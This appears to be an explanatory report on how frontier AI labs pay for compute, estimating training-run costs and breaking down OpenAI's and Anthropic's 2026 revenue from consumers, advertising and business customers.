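# Consumer revenue and state funding as drivers of frontier AI spending

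## What does a frontier training run cost, and who pays for it?

Frontier labs train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. A lab's main expense is compute, the computing power needed to train and run a model. Analysts measure compute in chips, arithmetic operations or dollars. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Consumers and businesses supply part of the money by paying to use the models. Investors, lenders, large technology companies and governments also provide funding.

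To train a model, a lab feeds a huge body of text and other data through thousands of chips for weeks or months, while software adjusts the billions of numbers that make up the model. The final training run produces the version the lab releases. Before that run, researchers test ideas at smaller scale, generate artificial training data and train models that nobody outside the lab ever sees. Research compute, which company accounts usually call R&D compute, covers all of this work, including the final run. The other large use of compute is inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Inference costs rise and fall with use, while research costs come before a model has earned anything.

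### The cost of a run

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, has broken down OpenAI's 2024 compute spending as far as the final training runs. OpenAI's compute budget has grown about sevenfold since then, but the breakdown is still a useful guide to proportions. It is based on press accounts of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. By those accounts, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion of "amortized" research compute, meaning that the accounts spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the schedule was two years, and so put the actual research outlay in 2024 at $2 billion. Adding this to training compute gives $5 billion of research compute in the broad sense, and inference brings the total to about $7 billion. With a three-year schedule, the $5 billion figure would have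 been $6 billion.

Of the $5 billion, only about $500 million went to final training runs. OpenAI has not itemized these, so Epoch AI had to estimate them. For GPT-4.5 it multiplied three quantities: between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days, at a rent of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives roughly $400 million, which makes this one model most of the sum. For the other models Epoch AI worked from the number of arithmetic operations in the run:

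cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 chip performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If the chips ran at a quarter of that speed (a utilization of 25%) and each cost $2 an hour, the run would have cost roughly $22 million to $110 million.

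The totals are less certain than they look. The investor documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter in them is a projection. They presumably also leave out Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Still, OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue that year and lost a great deal of money, which fits a compute bill of this size.

One company's spending in one year is weak evidence for a general pattern. Two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those disclosures with estimates of what the two labs' published models cost to train. It matches each spending period to the models released one quarter later, to allow for the gap between training and release.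 Final runs made up 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

For the Chinese labs, this comparison has solid spending totals but uncertain shares. Denain and Wu did not know the chips' utilization or rental price, so they drew both at random 50,000 times from plausible ranges to see how much the results varied. Their main text and appendix give different ranges for utilization during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and software scores its attempts. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and the estimate for it runs from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2% (90% interval: 6.4% to 23.5%), which is too low because the total still includes the research spending on Hailuo.

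A lab behind the frontier can copy what has worked elsewhere, so it may need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai does not. With data from only three companies and wide error bars, the safest conclusion is that most of a lab's research compute goes to working out what to train. Because the shares are measured in dollars and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

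### Compute bills in 2026

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2025 it split its compute about equally between research and inference. If that split still holds, and final training runs still take a tenth of research compute as they did in 2024, OpenAI's final runs in 2026 would cost around $2.5 billion in total. Both ratios are from earlier years, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

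Anthropic's figures are firmer because the company filed for a stock market listing in October 2026 and had to disclose its accounts. Its 2025 accounts are audited, but its 2026 quarterly figures are not. Compute and infrastructure cost it about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $5.6 billion in the second. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reported from the amended filing that the third-quarter cost was $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue. That is an annualized rate of close to $40 billion. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, and OpenAI's about threefold, by You's estimate.

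Some of this growth reflects higher prices rather than more computing, so spending is a rough guide to how much computing a lab gets. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute under short-term contracts, and it told investors that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity bought under multi-year contracts. Newer chips can have the opposite effect because they do more work per watt. OpenAI's data centres drew about three times as much power at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, but Epoch AI estimates that their computing capacity more than quadrupled.

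Labs often quote annualized revenue, which is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) uses it to compare labs that are growing too fast for yearly accounts to reflect their current revenue. For companies growing this fast, annualized revenue is far higher than the revenue they have actually taken in. Anthropic reported annualized revenue of $81 billion as of October 31, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), but its actual revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter and $33.2 billion over the first nine months of the year.

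How Anthropic divides its compute between research and inference is harder to establish. For 2025, Epoch AI relied on press reports that the company had spent $4.1 billion on training and had a gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue, which implies $2.7 billion for inference. For the first half of 2026, Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) cites two figures from the prospectus, $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion that he describes as computing and infrastructure costs for research and development. These cannot both be compute, because they add up to $12.1 billion, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reported a total compute and infrastructure expense of only $8.945 billion for the same six months.

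The $9.7 billion is most likely Anthropic's whole research and development expense, including salaries. Subtracting the $2.4 billion from the compute total leaves about $6.5 billion for research compute. About $3.2 billion of the research expense would then be staff and other costs, which is plausible for a company that spent $1.857 billion on personnel in the second quarter alone. The estimate for research compute could be too low, because the cost of serving customers may include things other than compute, or too high, because the remainder may include compute unrelated to research, such as free use of the models.

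| Lab and period | Research compute | Inference | Final runs as share of research compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $1.8bn | 9.6% | Press reports of investor documents; share estimated |
| MiniMax, Oct 2024 to Sept 2025 | $141m | – | 22.6% | Listing documents; share estimated |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216m | – | 12.3% | Listing documents; share estimated |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | – | Press reports; inference derived from margin |
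| Anthropic, Jan to June 2026 | about $6.5bn | about $2.4bn | – | Unaudited filing; research derived by subtraction |

Anthropic's compute expense may soon become harder for outsiders to interpret. Until recently the company mostly rented from cloud providers, and rent counts as an expense as soon as the capacity is available. It is now leasing equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that the accounts treat such leases more like capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. A company spreads the cost of these assets over the years it uses them. They also criticize Anthropic for not disclosing how much of its contracted capacity has arrived or is in use. The numbers are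 also provisional, since Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of the prospectus with the third-quarter results, carries the standard warning that its contents are incomplete and may change.

### Where a $20 subscription goes

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 can be used to estimate where a customer's $20 payment for a month of Claude goes. The estimate is an average across all of Anthropic's revenue, about 80% of which comes from businesses that pay by use, so an actual subscription may cost more or less to serve.

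About $11 of the $20 goes to compute and infrastructure, and the other $9 to staff and everything else. Roughly $3 of the $11 pays for answering customers' requests and $8 for research compute. If final training runs take a tenth of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, about 80 cents of the $20 pays for the final training run of the next released model.

Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of the hardware they use, so most of the $11 goes on rent to a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These companies are called hyperscalers because they own data centres on the largest scale. They buy their servers long before the subscriber pays. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, and servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning it. If the rent only covered that total cost, $6 to $7 of the subscriber's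 money would go towards servers. If the cloud company borrowed to buy the servers, part of the rent goes to the lender as interest and repayment.

The chipmaker is last in this chain but is paid early. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this works in one of Anthropic's leases. Anthropic commits to leasing a large number of Google-designed chips for five years. Based on that commitment, a company that exists only for this transaction borrows up to $34.5 billion from investment funds and banks, and Broadcom agrees to cover part of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. The company buys the chips as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments service the debt. The chipmaker is therefore paid with the lenders' money, which subscribers' payments to Anthropic help repay over the following years.

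A lab's compute bill and a hyperscaler's capex should not be added together, because the total can count the same servers twice. Suppose a cloud company buys servers for $10 billion and rents them to a lab for five years at $2.5 billion a year. The lab pays $12.5 billion in total, which covers the servers, power, interest and profit. Adding the two figures gives $22.5 billion for one set of servers. The two also do not match year by year, because the cloud company spends the $10 billion in the first year while the lab's rent is spread over five.

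Hyperscalers' capex and the labs' compute bills partly overlap, so adding them counts some spending twice, by an amount that is hard to correct for. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' expected AI capex for the year at nearly $700 billion, some of which secures future capacity through data-centre leases and power contracts. Much of the rest serves customers other than the frontier labs, which Epoch AI thinks probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Capex is therefore the better guide to how much computing capacity is coming, while a lab's compute bill is the better guide to how much it uses now. Only capex is visible for Google DeepMind, because it uses chips that its parent company owns and Google does not publish how many of them it gets.

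A lab's funding can also come from the companies it pays for compute. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports from the prospectus that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have each invested in Anthropic, and that they also sell it compute, buy its models and compete with it. If one of them invests $1 billion and the lab spends it on that company's cloud, the lab records $1 billion of funding and the cloud company records $1 billion of revenue, though none of the lab's customers has paid anything. OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the writer Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified, show how large a lab's payments to a cloud company can be. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) summarizes the accounts as showing that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and that it paid close to half of the $34 billion to Microsoft.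 Those payments exceeded OpenAI's revenue, so investors would have had to cover part of them even if all the revenue had gone to Microsoft.

### Three meanings of "finances"

Whether consumers, or investors, or governments "finance" frontier AI depends on which of three questions one is asking.

The simplest measure of who pays is the share of incoming cash that each source supplies. On this measure, customers now finance Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion from investors by October 2026 and still held $131 billion of it, and that its cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. It made an operating loss of about $0.7 billion over the same six months, but some expenses, such as pay in shares, use no cash. At OpenAI, by contrast, revenue covered less than two-fifths of costs in 2025.

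A lab that wants another $1 billion of compute, or that loses $1 billion of revenue, has to turn to whichever source can still provide more money, which may be one that supplies little of its cash today. Anthropic could draw on its $131 billion reserve, but a lab without one would have to sell shares, borrow or cut its plans. Anthropic contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so its costs for the coming year are largely fixed. Strauss and O'Reilly compare it to an airline that must pay for its leased aircraft whether or not the seats are full. A fall in revenue would therefore reduce profits or reserves well before it reduced the amount of computing.

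Expected revenue is the least visible of the three and may be the most important. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI found that lenders have since put up nearly that amount for the buildout, much of it before the company's revenue took off in 2026. Future revenue was to service those loans, so the lenders had to judge what customers would pay later, though suppliers' guarantees gave them some comfort. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

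If ten million people cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions to the same lab, it would lose $2.4 billion a year in revenue. Its spending on compute could stay almost the same if it had reserves and its lenders weren't concerned. But that spending could fall by far more than $2.4 billion if the lenders concluded that the revenue they were counting on for the next five years would not arrive.

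## How much do consumers pay?

Consumers pay for AI mostly through monthly subscriptions. They also generate revenue indirectly, when advertisers pay to reach them or shops pay commissions on purchases made through a chatbot. No other lab has disclosed a consumer business as large as OpenAI's, so most of what outsiders know about consumer revenue concerns ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's revenue and the consumer share

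OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 50% more than in the second, as Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*. Sacra, a research firm that follows private companies, puts the first two quarters at $5.7 billion and $6.7 billion. None of these figures is audited. OpenAI has projected about $35 billion for the whole year, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), which leaves $12.6 billion for the fourth quarter. OpenAI ended November with $50 billion in annualized revenue, about four times that amount but about 20% below its own expectations, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

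The annualized figure is uncertain. OpenAI revised it down from about $70 billion to $50 billion this autumn, partly because of a difference in accounting. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI adds the money from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, based on their recent use. The company declined to explain its method to Forlini. Epoch AI warns that companies sometimes make false claims about such figures despite legal incentives not to.

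Consumers supplied most of OpenAI's revenue until the middle of 2026. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* cites a report that Plus and Pro, the standard and premium consumer plans, had 35 million subscribers in October 2025. If each had paid $20 a month throughout 2025, they would have paid $8.4 billion, or 64% of OpenAI's $13.07 billion in revenue that year. This estimate is rough, and the real share could be lower because the number of subscribers grew during the year, or higher because Pro costs more than $20.

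OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders on August 14, 2026 that the company had "entered the year at 60-40" in favour of consumers, but that business revenue had since overtaken consumer revenue, according to TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. She had earlier expected the two to draw level only at the end of the year. On November 4, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a Wall Street Journal technology conference that most of the company's revenue now came from sales to businesses, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. Neither executive gave the exact current split.

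Consumers appear to be paying OpenAI more even as their share of its revenue falls. If the 60–40 split held for the whole first quarter, consumers paid about $3.4 billion and businesses $2.3 billion. If consumers supplied 48% of third-quarter revenue, they paid $4.8 billion, about 40% more than in the first quarter, while business revenue more than doubled.

Reports conflict on how fast OpenAI's consumer revenue grew in July. TNW reports that total revenue rose 20% that month and business revenue 32%, as does 杨 in *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*. But IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026) reports the 20% as growth in consumer revenue alone. The first version is likelier because two accounts support it. Since consumer and business revenue are about equal, it implies that consumer revenue grew by 8% to 10% in July.

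The consumer share may have been closer to 40% by the end of September. OpenAI told Forlini that its annualized business revenue doubled in the third quarter. Total annualized revenue was about $40 billion when Friar spoke. If businesses supplied half of that in July, their annualized revenue rose from about $15 billion at the start of the quarter to $30 billion at the end, leaving $20 billion of the $50 billion total for consumers. Consumer revenue would then have hardly grown between July and September, but this estimate relies on informal figures and could easily be wrong by several billion dollars.

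On these assumptions, consumers' quarterly payments to OpenAI will total $17 billion to $18 billion in 2026. That would cover about a third of the company's compute budget of roughly $50 billion for the year.

### How many users pay, and how much

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, and OpenAI said in early December that it has more than 100 million paying subscribers, so about one in twelve users pays. Including business plans, the number of subscribers has risen about 70% since February, from about 59 million to 100 million. The press widely reported that it had doubled, but Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, points out that the new total includes business plans and the February figure of 50 million did not. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* puts the number of paying business users in February at 9 million.

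| Date | Weekly users | Paying subscribers | Share who pay | Plans counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 800m | 35m | 4.4% | Plus and Pro |
| February 2026 | 900m | 50m | 5.6% | Consumer plans |
| February 2026 | 900m | 59m | 6.6% | Consumer and business plans |
| December 2026 | 1.2bn | 100m | 8.3% | Consumer and business plans |

OpenAI has not said how many of the 100 million are consumers. If business users still make up 15% of the total, as in February, there are 85 million consumer subscribers, or 7% of weekly users. If the number of business users has tripled to 27 million, there are 73 million consumer subscribers, or 6%. Some subscribers don't open ChatGPT in a given week, so the share of weekly users who pay is probably a little lower in both cases.

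The first quarter of 2026 gives the best estimate of what a subscriber pays, because OpenAI disclosed consumers' share of its revenue and the number of consumer subscribers for about the same time. The average subscriber paid about $23 a month, assuming that consumers supplied 60% of the quarter's $5.7 billion in revenue, that there were 50 million subscribers throughout, and that advertising, which had barely begun, brought in nothing.

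The inputs for the third quarter are weaker. Subtracting $250 million for advertising from estimated consumer revenue of $4.8 billion (48% of $10 billion), then dividing by an assumed average of 70 million consumer subscribers, gives about $22 per subscriber a month. The assumed average is between the February count and the December estimates. With 60 million subscribers the result would be $25, and with 80 million it would be $19. Average monthly revenue per subscriber seems to have stayed roughly level, so OpenAI's consumer revenue has probably grown because more people subscribe, not because each pays more.

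An average of $22 a month is high, given that the standard plan, Plus, has long cost $20 in the United States and the more limited ChatGPT Go costs $8 there and less in some other countries. A minority on expensive plans must be raising the average. If 4% of subscribers paid $200 a month and the rest were split equally between Go and Plus at American prices, the average would be about $21, and the 4% would supply more than a third of the revenue. The real mix is unknown, but under any plausible one, OpenAI's consumer income depends heavily on a few million people who use ChatGPT a great deal.

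### Why a flat price leaves the lab exposed

Those heavy users are also the ones who cost the most to serve. Under a flat subscription the price stays the same however much a customer uses the model, while the cost of inference rises with every request:

monthly margin per subscriber = price − average use × cost per unit of use

In an invented example, 100 subscribers each pay a lab $20 a month. Ninety of them ask occasional questions and cost the lab $5 each, while ten run long tasks and cost it $100 each. The lab collects $2,000, spends $1,450 and keeps $550. If ten of the light users start running long tasks too, the lab's costs rise to $2,400 and it loses $400 on the same revenue.

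Customers who pay a flat fee have no reason to limit their use, since an extra request costs them nothing. Raising the fee for everyone can make the problem worse, because light users, whose fees cover the cost of heavy users, are the most likely to cancel. A business that pays by use does not cause this problem, because its bill rises with the lab's costs.

AI agents make the exposure larger. The number of answers a person can read in a day used to limit how much one subscriber could cost, but an agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, often for hours, without waiting for the user to type. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI extended its always-on agents, called dots, to Plus subscribers worldwide. Its announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, describes a dot that watches apartment listings or looks for a better deal on an internet bill.

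OpenAI can protect itself by limiting use, charging heavy users more, or making each request cheaper. It introduced a $500 monthly plan in September, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (2026). Friar told shareholders in August that the newest model was 54% more efficient at coding tasks done by agents. That gain would keep costs level if agents roughly doubled the amount of work per subscriber, but not if they increased it tenfold. Whether subscriptions cover their costs matters for training because a lab has a limited number of chips under contract at any time, and chips serving subscribers at a loss are unavailable for research.

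### Advertising and shopping

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American users on the free and cheaper plans. By late March it reported annualized advertising revenue of $100 million and more than 600 advertisers. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on August 31, OpenAI reported annualized advertising revenue of $1 billion and tens of thousands of advertisers. SentiSense's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads reach a $1 billion run rate* explains that the $1 billion is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so advertisements brought in about $83 million that month.

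In early December Friar gave two newer annualized figures, $2 billion before the holiday season (about $5.5 million a day) and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, November 30 (about $8 million a day). The higher figure followed a spike on Cyber Monday, when shops advertise far more than usual, and EconoTimes notes that nobody has yet verified whether that pace will last. The $2 billion figure, or 4% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, is the better guide to the size of the business.

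Actual advertising revenue for 2026 will be much smaller than any recent annualized figure. Drawing straight lines between the reported figures gives about $0.8 billion for the year. SentiSense reports that OpenAI had set a 2026 advertising target of $2.5 billion. OpenAI will reach about a third of that target if it refers to revenue received during the year, but is close to it if it refers to the annualized pace at the end of the year.

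Shopping fees matter even less. The Keyword describes OpenAI's idea as combining the question, recommendation and purchase in one conversation, and betting that a huge audience will attract merchants. OpenAI has not yet presented shopping fees as a significant source of income. When it listed the parts of its business model in August, it named advertising, consumer subscriptions, business products and pay-per-use access for developers, but not shopping.

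### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic's consumer business is smaller than OpenAI's. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use. The other 20%, which would have been $3.4 billion in the third quarter, is an upper limit on its consumer revenue because it may include subscriptions that companies buy for their staff. OpenAI earned an estimated $4.8 billion from consumers in the same quarter. Consumers supply at most about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue and between two-fifths and a half of OpenAI's.

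Google is harder to compare. Faisal notes that neither Google nor any other rival has disclosed a paying audience on the scale of ChatGPT's, and without a subscriber count or a revenue figure for the Gemini app, there is no way to calculate revenue per subscriber. Google can also afford to give more away because advertising funds much of what it does. Low consumer revenue from Gemini would therefore be a poor guide to how much Google can spend on training.

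### Could consumers pay much more?

The best evidence for further growth is that the share of users who pay keeps rising. Counting consumer and business plans together, it rose from 6.6% to 8.3% in nine months while the number of users grew by a third. If another 1% of today's weekly users subscribed, that would add 12 million subscribers. They would bring in $3.2 billion a year at $22 a month, or about $1.2 billion at the American price of Go. The lower figure is probably closer, since people who have used ChatGPT free for years are unlikely to start with an expensive plan.

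Advertising has more room to grow relative to its size. About 1.1 billion weekly users pay nothing, and at the pace before the holidays each brought in less than $2 a year from advertisers, compared with more than $260 from a typical subscriber. OpenAI began selling ads directly in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa only at the end of August. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* reports that OpenAI is also working on new ad formats and better ways to measure results.

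It is less clear whether the advertisements work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* mentions agencies that had complained on LinkedIn, days before OpenAI's August announcement, that they saw no results from the ads. These complaints are anecdotal, and advertisers have since doubled their spending, but some of that money may come from trial budgets that companies will cut if sales do not follow. Analysts quoted in Newswav's *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* expected advertising to be a significant new source of revenue but thought it could damage users' trust.

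Consumer revenue may have a ceiling, because eleven in twelve users still don't pay four years after ChatGPT's launch. Many of them can get a capable assistant from a rival for free, which limits what OpenAI can charge and how far it can restrict the free version. OpenAI reached a billion users seven months after its target of the end of 2025. *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026) attributes the delay to competition from Google and Anthropic. OpenAI then gained another 200 million users in about four months, so growth had not plateaued. There is less evidence that free rivals draw away paying subscribers, whose number rose throughout this period.

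OpenAI's own priorities are a stronger sign of a limit. *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* (Neely, 2026) describes a December 3 memo in which Brockman told staff that the number of ChatGPT users is no longer the measure that counts. OpenAI will keep the free and cheap plans, but it will sometimes build first for "people and companies who can pay for a new capability". If OpenAI expected its free users to become profitable soon, it would have less reason to put them second, although a company preparing for a stock market listing might do so anyway to improve its next few quarters.

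Consumer revenue can probably keep growing, but only a large increase would change how much OpenAI can spend on compute. To bring in another $10 billion a year, a fifth of its 2026 compute budget, OpenAI would need about 38 million more subscribers at the current average price, or about 104 million more on Go. To add that much alone, advertising would have to grow to six times its size before the holidays.

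## How much do businesses and software developers pay?

Businesses pay frontier labs mainly by buying tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, or seats, which are monthly subscriptions for individual employees. Many buy tokens through a cloud company that resells the lab's models. OpenAI has disclosed little about its business sales. The fullest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus of October 26, and its November 2 amendment.

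### Tokens and seats

Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens that a customer sends to its Opus 5.5 model and $20 per million tokens that the model generates, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the amended prospectus. Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much, and Fable 5.1 costs two and a half times as much.

A developer who sends Opus 5.5 a question with 2,000 tokens of code and gets a 500-token answer pays 1.8 cents. If the developer instead asks an agent to find and fix a bug, the agent might call the model 50 times, reading 40,000 tokens and writing 2,000 each time. That adds up to two million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, which costs $10 before any discount for rereading the same text. Revenue from this developer rises more than 500-fold without any new customers.

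Per-seat plans work more like consumer subscriptions. A standard seat on Anthropic's Team plan costs $25 a month and a premium seat $125, with discounts for paying annually. The Enterprise plan starts at $20 a seat, but companies pay separately for tokens, so their bills still depend mostly on use.

Usage charges brought Anthropic $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of its revenue. Subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion. Consumer revenue could be higher than that, because individual developers pay usage charges too. Customer size gives a firmer upper limit. In the year to September, customers that each spent at least $100,000 supplied 74% of revenue, and these are almost certainly all businesses. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the other 26%, an average of $230 each. Consumers therefore supplied at most 26% of revenue, and probably less, since many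 of the smaller customers must be small firms.

### Counting sales through cloud companies

*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from sales through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's marketplaces. The cloud company collects the customer's payment and keeps a share. A lab can count the whole payment as revenue (gross accounting) or only the part it receives (net accounting).

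Suppose two labs each sell $100 of tokens directly and $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20. The lab that uses gross accounting reports $200 of revenue and a $20 expense, while the lab that uses net accounting reports $180 of revenue. Both have $180 left to pay for everything else, but the first reports 11% more revenue. If the cloud company kept $80, the labs would report $200 and $120.

Anthropic's prospectus shows that it uses gross accounting for sales through cloud partners, according to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). OpenAI has used net accounting. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* estimates that OpenAI receives about 20 cents of each dollar a customer spends through a cloud partner and reports only those 20 cents as revenue.

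The difference could erase Anthropic's third-quarter lead over OpenAI, $17.0 billion to $10 billion. If cloud companies still made 48% of Anthropic's sales and kept a fifth of the revenue from those sales, Anthropic's net revenue was about $15.3 billion. If they kept four-fifths, as OpenAI's partner apparently does, it was $10.4 billion. The true figure is probably nearer the top of this range, because a cut of four-fifths would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's positive cash flow. However, Futurum Group notes that the percentages vary between partnerships.

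### Growth and margins

Anthropic's revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and about 47% in the third.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result | Revenue per $1 of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.4bn | – | – | – |
| Q4 2025 | $2.0bn | 48% | – | about $0.70 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7bn | 132% | –$1.7bn | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6bn | 144% | +$1.0bn | $2.08 |
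| Q3 2026 | $17.0bn | 47% | –$0.6bn | $1.72 |

Some entries in the table come from subtracting one published total from another. Anthropic added $5.4 billion in revenue in the third quarter, down from $6.8 billion in the second, the first time it had added less than in the quarter before. But its revenue had grown at a similarly slow rate at the end of 2025, when the company was an eighth of the size, so the faster growth in the first half of 2026 may have been the exception.

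Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that new model versions with lower prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52%. Mowshowitz attributes more of the slowdown to the models themselves. He says customers disliked several versions of Opus, Fable had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that businesses use less AI in the third quarter, and he expected growth to recover in the fourth. There was little sign of a recovery by the end of October, when Sacra estimates that annualized revenue was $80 billion, up from $65 billion in July. That is growth of 23% in three to four months.

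OpenAI says its annualized business revenue doubled in the third quarter, an increase of about $15 billion on the rough estimate above. Anthropic's total revenue grew by about as much between July and October, but from a larger base. OpenAI has published no accounts that would let outsiders check its claim.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. For Anthropic, this cost was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which implies a margin of 85%, matching the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Kahn reports that this cost rose 135% in a year. Revenue rose fourteenfold over the same period, so the margin a year earlier was about 12%.

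The 85% margin may overstate how profitable the business is, depending on where Anthropic records the cloud companies' cut. These companies sold about $7.8 billion of its services in those six months. If they kept a fifth and Anthropic included that in the $2.4 billion of costs, only $0.8 billion would remain for serving all its paying customers. That is less than it spent a year earlier, when revenue was a fourteenth as large, so Anthropic probably records much of the cut under other expenses. Deducting the whole cut would lower the margin to about 76%, which is still high.

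Neither margin includes research, which costs Anthropic far more than serving customers. In 2025 it made an operating loss of more than $8 billion on $4.6 billion of revenue. Its loss over the first nine months of 2026 was only $1.3 billion. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss to expensive short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter.

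Anthropic's net loss is a poor measure of the health of its business. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion over nine months, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment to the value of financing agreements. Operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the same period.

### Who the customers are, and how much they spend on coding

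*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the number of Anthropic customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September. More than 1,900 of them spent over $1 million, and about 250 spent over $10 million. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, was about 900%, meaning existing customers paid about nine times as much. Lorica attributes this to customers who started small, and few of them could multiply their spending by nine again.

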